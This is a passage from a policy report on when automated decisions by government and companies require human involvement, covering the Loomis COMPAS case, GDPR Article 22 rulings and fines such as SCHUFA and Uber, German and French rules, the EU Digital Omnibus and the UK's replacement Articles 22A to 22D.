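The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. The court allowed judges to consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give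 other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Any report to a Wisconsin court that includes COMPAS scores must now state these limits, along with five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
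- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The warning about group data is another form of the argument from individual circumstances. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases.

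The limits are hard to apply. The court let the score influence whether a judge thinks supervision would be safe, but not whether the judge imprisons the defendant. When the only options are probation and prison, those are nearly the same question. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the boundary by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is sensible, but a judge who did rely on the score could still list other reasons afterwards. The trial judge said that Loomis's sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. Loomis's lawyer gave this some support by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS, but a judge's account of what they would have done is difficult to test.

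Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, thought the court had not understood the program. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused to accept a brief from the company. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any such tool they considered.

A rule that a human must make the final decision would have changed nothing for Loomis, who had a human judge throughout. Neither he nor the judge could find out whether the score was right. Under any of the arguments above, a human had to make the decision, but the judge's role was *meaningful human involvement* in this report's sense only if the judge had enough information to know when to ignore the score.

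### What rights groups asked for in 2025 and 2026

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, takes a broad view of which decisions matter. Its page *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), published in May and updated in October, covers automated decisions by landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police and others that may affect people's rights. The group calls for transparency, due process for the people affected, and assessments of bias and other harms, and describes these as only a beginning. Its call for transparency links to a September 2025 post supporting California's "No Robo Bosses" bill on automated decisions at work.

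EFF wants government systems that support consequential decisions to be "interpretable, explainable and auditable", and adds that many of the most popular types of AI are not. An agency could meet these demands without having a human decide each case. But they are stricter than a human requirement in one respect, because they would rule out an unexplainable system even if an official signed every decision. They would probably have ruled out COMPAS as Wisconsin's courts used it in 2016.

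Economic Justice Australia wants human discretion over payments that people live on. Its demand covers fewer kinds of decision than EFF's page but would require more human involvement in each. EFF wants to inspect systems because it worries that they are secret and biased, while Economic Justice Australia had clients who lost their income because nobody considered their circumstances, so it wants a person to do so.

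### Whether "serious" is too vague

Under the broad rule, it can be unclear what counts as a serious consequence for someone's rights. Losing a home obviously counts, and losing a bus pass might if it is the person's only way to get to dialysis. Two agencies could classify the same decision differently, and an agency with a backlog would have a reason to classify very few decisions as serious. Legal effects are easier to recognise, but that category includes minor decisions such as parking fines.

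Supporters can reply that many legal terms are vague, and that US courts have still drawn fairly definite rules from one of them, due process. In a case Citron discusses, for example, the Supreme Court held that pupils facing a short suspension from school, unlike welfare recipients, have no right to a full evidentiary hearing. But settling such rules took years of litigation, and the uncertainty harmed people who lost benefits in the meantime.

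A legislature could handle doubtful cases better by requiring a human for every decision with legal or serious effects, then publishing a list of exempt types, such as parking fines and routine renewals. When an agency automated a new kind of decision, the requirement would apply until someone made a public case for an exemption. Mistakenly leaving a decision type off this list would use staff time unnecessarily, whereas leaving one off a narrow rule's list of covered decisions would deprive people of protection. The rule would still be vague, but agencies would have to argue for exemptions instead of claimants having to argue for coverage.

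### Consistent machines and prejudiced officials

Some people have good reason to fear human discretion. A claimant whose local office treats people of her ethnicity badly may prefer a program that applies the same rule to everyone. Citron concedes that errors in code are likely to help some people and harm others more or less at random, whereas a prejudiced official repeatedly harms the same group. She accepts automation where human bias is a greater risk than people trusting machines too much.

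When a decision does need discretion, she proposes using software to structure that discretion. The program can list the factors an official should consider and make the official record their reasons and the weight they gave to each factor. A prejudiced official can still enter a respectable reason, but the records would let an auditor compare how often each official refuses people from different groups.

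A consistent program can also be unfair. The Wisconsin court cited an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS. COMPAS's developer disputed this. If ten officials in an office of 100 are prejudiced, about a tenth of the applicants will meet one, but a biased program will process every applicant. But an agency can correct a program overnight, which it can't do with ten officials.

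The legal writer David Lat says in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that at least some research has found a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. This gives the broad view some support, particularly in court. But we can't infer from it whether someone waiting for rent money would choose a human's answer in six weeks over a machine's answer today, or whether people who have experienced official prejudice share the average view. A person can also think human judges are fairer and want one only for an appeal. A right to choose a human would suit people on both sides of this disagreement, but requiring a human to decide every case would force a claimant who was trying to avoid a prejudiced official to deal with him.

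## How European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions

The EU already had a rule triggered by "legal effects" when Global Partners Digital asked UNESCO for one in 2021. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article has three exceptions, and where one applies, an organisation generally has to involve a human only if the person affected asks.

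### From French profiles to Article 22

Under France's 1978 data protection law, a court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its decision even partly on an automated profile of their personality. Government bodies and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. Under the rule for courts, the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin would probably have had to ignore the COMPAS score.

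The EU adopted the weaker rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. It restricted favourable decisions less than unfavourable ones. A lender could approve a loan application automatically, but to refuse one automatically it needed safeguards such as a chance for the applicant to put their point of view.

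The GDPR dropped this special treatment of approvals, along with the condition that the processing must evaluate the person. It added explicit consent as an exception and, for the first time, named human intervention as a safeguard. Article 22 now comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone made a decision about a person?
2. Did automated processing alone produce it?
3. Does it have a legal effect or a similarly significant one?
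4. If so, is it necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent?
5. If one of these exceptions applies, are the required safeguards in place?

Article 22 does not apply if the answer to any of the first three questions is no, though the rest of the GDPR still does. When Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful if the answer to the fourth or fifth question is no.

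### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the information, and argued that only the lenders made decisions.

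In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score to applicants, and the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR, though worded as a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, is a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

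Under the ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a human approves the outcome at the end of the process. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the credit agency's score, the agency has already made the decision and needs its own exception under Article 22.

The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If a bank's staff instead looked at payslips and approved 40 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, the score would be only one piece of evidence, and calculating it would probably not count as a decision. Banks can therefore keep the agencies that supply their scores outside Article 22 by examining cases properly, which the rule is meant to encourage. But an agency with thousands of customers can't easily find out how each of them uses its scores.

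Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

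### How much a human has to do

Article 22 doesn't define "solely", so an employer could try to avoid it by having someone click "approve" on every dismissal. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an organisation routinely applies a machine's output without anyone having real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

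The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), expanded on this test in a draft it put out for consultation in March 2025. Under the draft, as PPC Land describes it, assessors need real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when a case calls for it. The second condition is harder to check, because an assessor who has never overruled the software may have seen only correct recommendations or may not be reading the files. To tell which from the overruling rate, an inspector would also need to know how often the software is wrong, which they could estimate by having someone else decide a sample of the same cases without seeing its recommendations.

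The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of the drivers in its case, most of them from the UK, after accusing them of fraud. It argued that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases its software flagged. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had given too little evidence of what the team did, and that on this evidence the human role was not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

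The drivers could not have proved this themselves, since they had no way of knowing what happened in Kraków. In practice, a company that relies on human involvement needs to record more than an employee's name, such as what the reviewer looked at, how long they took and why they agreed.

The court also applied Article 22 to decisions less drastic than dismissal, including Ola's fraud probability scores, its earnings profiles of drivers and its automatic deductions from their pay. It reached a similar conclusion about how Uber's software allocated rides and set fares. A single ride is worth little, but a driver's income depends on thousands of these decisions. The drivers wanted information, and the court ordered the companies to explain the main factors in their automated decisions. It did not require a person to approve each one, which would make ride-hailing impractical. In October 2023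 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not given two drivers an adequate explanation.

### The €825 million fine

The AP later reached its own decision on Uber in a separate case that began in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, a human rights group filed a complaint there in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP took over the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced the fine four days later.

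The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers they suspected of fraud and of drivers with low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The AP found that these were automated decisions because of what CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention". It found that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

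This finding is simpler than the one in Amsterdam, where the court had to judge whether the Kraków team's work was meaningful. If there was no reviewer, nobody needs to assess the quality of the review. The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but it adds little to the law on how much a human reviewer has to do.

Uber disputes part of the finding. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes suspensions for suspected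 fraud.

The argument about brief suspensions may be the more interesting one on appeal because it concerns the third question, whether the effect is significant. The lower Amsterdam court held in 2021 that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. The AP evidently disagrees. A driver who pays weekly for a leased car may be in trouble after a few days without work, but one who works one evening a month may not notice the block. The software can't distinguish between these drivers, so the AP's view is safer for drivers.

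Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions "first". Her demand for prior review fits Article 22 if no exception applied. Uber could try to argue that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers. If that argument succeeded, the company would have had to provide human intervention only when a driver requested it, though it would still have had to inform drivers properly.

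Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October. The fine may be overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

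### Legal and similarly significant effects

The GDPR's introduction lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should consider how strongly a decision affects someone's circumstances, choices and behaviour, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against people.

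The amounts involved can be small. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The national court that referred the case assumed that Article 22 applied. Such a refusal can affect more than phone service, since someone without a contract may find it harder to apply for jobs or log in to a bank account.

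Article 22 sets no minimum for how serious a legal effect must be, so it covers even an automated parking fine. Such cases rarely cause trouble because a government can authorise them by law. The rule therefore covers a very wide range of decisions and relies on its exceptions to remain workable.

### The three exceptions

An organisation may automate a decision if this is *necessary for a contract* with the person. Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation can't use this exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well. In their example, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove irrelevant ones and produce a shortlist. An employer with 30 applications could read them all. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice took a similarly strict view of the word "necessary" in another part of the GDPR.

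The second exception is for decisions *authorised by EU or member state law*. The law must include suitable safeguards for people's rights. This exception matters most for government decisions, since a state can use it to authorise its own automated decisions. If a parliament passes such a law to let software refuse housing benefit, Article 22 doesn't require a human to look at every refusal.

*Explicit consent* is the third exception. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so it is a weak legal basis for an organisation with power over the person. A job applicant who must agree to automated screening or give up on the job has no real choice. If a bank offered a choice between an automated answer today and a human answer next week, consent to the automated answer would be meaningful.

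Even under these exceptions, decisions generally can't rely on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

### A human on request

When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves that law to set the safeguards, but in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice interpreted the article as requiring the same three rights.

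None of these rights requires anyone to look at a case before the decision takes effect. Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 loan applications and refuses 200, and 20 of the refused applicants ask for human review. Staff then examine those 20 cases, while software alone has decided the other 980. This is lawful if an exception applies and the lender has told applicants about their rights. The EU's rule therefore covers a broad range of decisions but requires only review on request, a much lighter duty than "final human determination".

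People can use this right only if they know they have it. PPC Land reports that an AP survey from April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human when an automated system made a decision about them.

The review can also be slow. The GDPR gives organisations a month to respond to a request under Article 22, and they can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. The Australians who lost their payments went without income for four weeks, so a review that took the full month would have come after most of the harm. National law can set shorter deadlines or keep payments going during a review, but Article 22 requires neither.

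A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to know the reasons for it, which was the main issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The credit agency cited trade secrecy and refused to explain its assessment fully. Austrian authorities and courts ordered it to provide more information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, declined to act because it thought the agency had already complied.

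The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could understand them. It may be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result, for instance that they would have got a phone contract with one fewer unpaid bill. If the organisation claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

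In the Loomis case, the European approach would have let a court examine COMPAS's secret weights in confidence. Such disclosure also makes human review more meaningful, since a reviewer who doesn't know why the software refused an application can do little except agree or start again.

### Police and passenger data

Police criminal investigations fall under a separate 2016 directive rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. There is no exception for contracts or consent, which would make little sense for a suspect. Favourable legal effects don't trigger the ban, so police could more easily let software close a minor case against someone than open one.

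Air passengers get stronger protection. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger records to national authorities, whose software compares the records with databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must individually review every match before the authorities act on it, and they can't take a decision that seriously affects a passenger based on the software alone.

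A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In its 2022 judgment (C-817/19), the Court of Justice cited European Commission figures showing that at least five out of six people whom the software matched in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. If officials had trusted the software without reviewing its matches, these travellers would have wrongly come under suspicion.

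The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. States must give reviewers clear and precise criteria, and a reviewer's conclusion takes precedence over the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or the weight of each criterion without human review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why the software picked out a passenger, the reviewer can't review the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

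So the Court required human review and also limited the kind of software a person may be asked to check, a limit that Article 22 does not contain. The reasoning should apply to any opaque system whose output an official has to review, but the judgment depends on the directive's phrase "pre-determined criteria", so it doesn't automatically extend to welfare or credit decisions.

This review is feasible because it covers only the passengers whom the software matched, a small share of the total. It therefore does not catch dangerous passengers whom the software missed.

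The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has its own version of the restriction in Article 9 of its modernised data protection convention, known as Convention 108+. This version is closer to a right to be heard than the EU's. A law can authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards. Where no such law applies, an agency might comply by letting people explain themselves before the software decides, though it is unclear whether having a language model read the explanation would be enough.

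### Germany's rule on discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure restricts fully automated decisions regardless of how serious they are. Under section 35a, in force since 2017, an authority may issue such a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official has neither discretion nor room for judgement in assessing the facts. An official has discretion when the law allows a choice between outcomes, and room for judgement when the law uses a term such as "suitable" and leaves the authority to decide who meets it.

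This puts Danielle Citron's argument about rules and standards into a statute. It would also have made it unlawful to automate the Australian cancellations from the day "must" changed to "may", without anyone having to argue about how serious the loss was. The case is harder under Article 22 because the department could have pointed to the officers' checks and argued that the decision was not solely automated, though a court that followed the Amsterdam judgment might well have rejected that argument.

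Discretion is a convenient test for when to require a human because lawyers can usually find it by reading the statute. But it is a better guide to how complex a decision is than to how much harm it can do. A law that leaves officials no choice can still take away someone's only income, and an official may have discretion over something as minor as the date of a street party. A government that wants to automate can also remove discretion from the law. The software would then be lawful, but people with unusual circumstances would be worse off because even a human could no longer help them.

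Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so other statutes can override it. Germany's separate rules for taxes and social benefits allow full automation where there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and they don't mention discretion. A tax return with nothing unusual in it can go through the system without anyone reading it. A benefits authority that uses automation must still consider relevant facts from the person that the automated process would not have picked up. This helps when facts don't fit on a form, but only if the form has a free-text box and an entry there sends the case to an official.

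### France's limits on self-learning systems

When France adapted its law to the GDPR in 2018, it allowed government bodies to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Members of parliament challenged this before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws. The Council upheld the provision that June because of the conditions attached to it (decision 2018-765 DC).

The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain how it worked in their case. The person can appeal to the authority, which then can't rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm can't use sensitive data. The authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

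The Council also required authorities to be able to explain, in detail and in terms the person can understand, how the system processed the person's data. Authorities therefore can't rely solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about passenger data four years later. A model that learned from past cases but doesn't change once in use might satisfy the limit on self-revising algorithms. The authority would still have to explain its decisions in detail, which is difficult for a large neural network.

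In France, a human gets involved only on appeal, as under the GDPR's exceptions, but an authority can't fully automate decisions with a system it doesn't understand. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit may have a better chance of correcting the error if an explainable program made the decision than if an official signed it on the advice of an opaque program.

### The Commission's rewrite of Article 22

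On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently begins with a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new text would instead state that organisations may make such decisions only if one of the three exceptions applies. For the contract exception, it would no longer matter whether a human could have made the decision.

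The change of opening mainly affects emphasis, because "You have a right not to be subject to this, except in three cases" and "organisations may do this only in three cases" permit the same decisions. However, courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of conditions less strictly.

The change to the contract exception is more important. Suppose the lender with 200 refusals has enough staff to read all of them. On the strict reading of "necessary", it can't rely on the exception because a human could do the work, but the Commission's text would allow it to. A lender always has to decide on an application before it signs a loan contract, so the exception might cover almost every automated lending decision. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a human, since the Commission didn't change the safeguards, but in practice a human would review many private companies'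 decisions only on request instead of beforehand.

PPC Land suggests that the proposal would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That is probably right for the deactivations, but Uber would still have had to show that they were necessary for its contracts with drivers, tell drivers about the automated decisions, and offer them human review. The proposal would change much less for public benefits, because governments mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

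### What the governments and Parliament are doing with it

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seemed at first to reject the change. Their first full draft on the GDPR was the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), noting that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. In *The Digital Omnibus*, published on 17 March, EDRi called Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards" and described the proposal to weaken it as "no longer present".

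This was premature, because part of the idea returned over the next few months in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law and guide courts in interpreting it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its recital 38 also appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts, that a human's ability to make the decision "does not prevent the controller" (the organisation responsible for the data) from automating it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

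A recital can't override the article it explains, but it could still change the outcome, because "necessary" is open to interpretation and judges often consult recitals. A lender could cite recital 38 to argue that having enough staff to read applications is irrelevant. The May draft would restore the wording of a right but still give businesses much of what the Commission had offered them.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The reported disputes were about cookies, personal data and AI training. Neither Rudl nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions Article 22 among the main points. The omission suggests that automated decisions were not a major cause of disagreement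 by then, but it doesn't show whether the final position kept the wording from May. EDRi's relief in March is not good evidence of the governments' final position.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and it cannot negotiate a final text with the governments until it does. EU leaders had wanted agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, according to a progress note from the Council of the EU (2026), but that is no longer realistic for this package. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule.

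The existing Article 22 remains in force. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, plans a joint enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. The EU's AI Act also covers hiring software, but Article 22 already applies to an employer whose program rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications. An employer with 30 applicants would find it hard to argue that automatic rejection is necessary under the present text, but it would be easier if the Commission's version became law.

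## The case for allowing automation with human review on request

Where one of the EU's exceptions applies, software can refuse someone a loan, and a person reviews the application only if the applicant asks. The United Kingdom has made this the default for most automated decisions, and California and Brazil have their own versions. Supporters think a right to request human review protects people almost as well as reviewing every case, and spares everyone else the cost and delay.

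### Why wait for a complaint

Suppose a housing agency receives 10,000 applications for a rent subsidy. Its software approves 8,000 and refuses 2,000, and 300 of the refused applicants dispute the result. The agency has 300 hours of staff time for reviews. If staff have to check every application before anyone gets an answer, they have less than two minutes for each. If they review only the disputed refusals, they have an hour for each, which is enough to phone the applicant and read the documents she sends.

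Checking every decision first also delays the 8,000 approvals. A family that plainly qualifies gains nothing by waiting six weeks for someone to confirm that the software was right, and it may fall behind on the rent in the meantime.

As a compromise, however, the agency could approve applications automatically and have staff check only the refusals, at nine minutes each, so no approval would be late. The argument about delay therefore defeats a rule requiring a human in every decision, but not one requiring a human only in adverse decisions. To argue against the narrower rule, supporters of review on request need to show that spending an hour on each of 300 disputed refusals corrects more mistakes than spending nine minutes on each of 2,000 refusals.

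Human review on request might catch mistakes that checking every refusal in advance would miss. People who dispute a refusal often know something the agency doesn't, for instance that a high payslip included a one-off month of overtime. Staff who check refusals in advance usually see only the file the software used. Mistakes are probably also more common among disputed refusals than among refusals in general, because people who know they don't qualify have little reason to complain.

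But the result depends heavily on whether the people wrongly refused complain. Say 100 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong, and the nine-minute checks would catch 40 of them. If 60 of those 100 people complain and reviewers correct 55 of the mistakes, review on request does better. If only 25 complain, it does worse, even if reviewers correct every mistake they see.

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people in the United States should be able to contest decisions made by AI. They wanted more protection than Americans had. The British government's use of much the same remedy to replace a stricter rule is harder to defend.

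### Why the UK changed its law

The British reform began as a proposal to abolish Article 22. In 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs, led by Iain Duncan Smith, argued that the article blocked some automated decisions that were better than a human's but allowed biased or inexplicable ones if a person had reviewed them. The government consulted on abolition, met strong opposition, and decided in 2022 to turn the article into a right to certain safeguards. A Conservative bill to do this lapsed at the 2024 election. The Labour government kept the plan, and Parliament approved it in June 2025. The government calls the result a "more permissive framework", according to the law firm Wiggin.

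The taskforce was right that a human reviewer doesn't fix a bad system. The new law addresses only half of the taskforce's complaint. It lets organisations automate more decisions, but the safeguards still don't apply when a person has properly considered and accepted a biased recommendation.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the country's data protection regulator, listed the expected benefits in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). They are quicker answers for consumers, more consistent use of rules, and better fraud detection. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, thinks algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. That would be a large gain for taxpayers, but it doesn't show whether a claimant whom the software wrongly suspects can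 get the mistake corrected.

In 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions, compared with 10% of the large ones. The ICO points out that many organisations keep some human involvement and label their systems "decision support", so they don't count themselves as automating decisions. That makes the figures weaker evidence for supporters of the reform, who could take them as a sign that the old law held businesses back.

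The ICO also cites a government survey in which 91% of adults were concerned about computers increasingly making important decisions about them without human involvement. This doesn't show whether a right to appeal would reassure these people. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the new law and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported.

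### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's copy of Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or health. As before the reform, a decision is significant if it has legal or similarly significant effects, whether it is an approval or a refusal. The reform changed what an organisation must do once a decision meets that test.

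The test is looser for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, an organisation can't fully automate it unless it meets one of two conditions:

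- The decision rests entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or a law requires or authorises it, and in either case there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

Software that assesses disability benefit claims must use health data, so even to approve a claim automatically, the department needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. This restriction doesn't apply to software that refuses an ordinary loan based on income and unpaid bills.

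Article 22B also bars organisations from fully automating a significant decision if their legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. Organisations can rely on these purposes without weighing the effects on the person. Outside these two restrictions, an organisation needs only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. The lender that refuses 200 applicants no longer has to show that automating the refusals is necessary for a contract.

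In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the automated decisions it has made about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest those decisions. It does not require the organisation to keep a payment going or an account open until the reviewer has finished.

Article 22D lets ministers adjust the scheme by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They can specify whether a certain kind of check counts as meaningful human involvement, or whether a certain kind of decision is similarly significant. They could declare that a brief account suspension isn't similarly significant, which would settle the point Uber is disputing in the Netherlands. They have no such power over decisions with legal effects. They can also add safeguards, including deadlines, but can't remove the four in the Act.

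### What the regulator expects

The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026, and a statutory code of practice is to follow (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced. The new body still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026. Organisations have had to comply for ten months without final guidance on what "meaningful" means.

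The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a fairly high standard for human involvement. A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. That person should have the authority and competence that the EU guidelines require, and should also understand the system's logic and limits. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count. Spot checks aren't enough either, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. But a manager who reviews a clocking-in system's records before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved.

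Human involvement can vary within a single process. The ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because the software gave a low score. The rejection may have had no meaningful human involvement, even though the same manager handled both applications.

Some decisions, such as freezing a bank account, are significant for only some of the people they affect. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify those people. The Uber driver with a weekly car lease would therefore be covered.

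The draft's definition of a "decision" is weak. The ICO thinks a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a simple rule that a human set in advance. Its example is a shop that accepts some payment cards and not others. But the ICO also lists tax bills and refused benefits among decisions with legal effects, and software often produces these by applying fixed rules. If a British agency cancelled payments by a very simple rule, as Australia's computer did, it could argue that the computer had made no decision, so claimants had no right under Article 22C to have a human look at the cancellation. The Act contains no such exclusion, and the final guidance would be safer without it.

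For fully automated decisions, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires an explanation of the particular decision. Repeating a privacy notice about how the system works in general isn't enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risks the system identified. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it gives the person the result.

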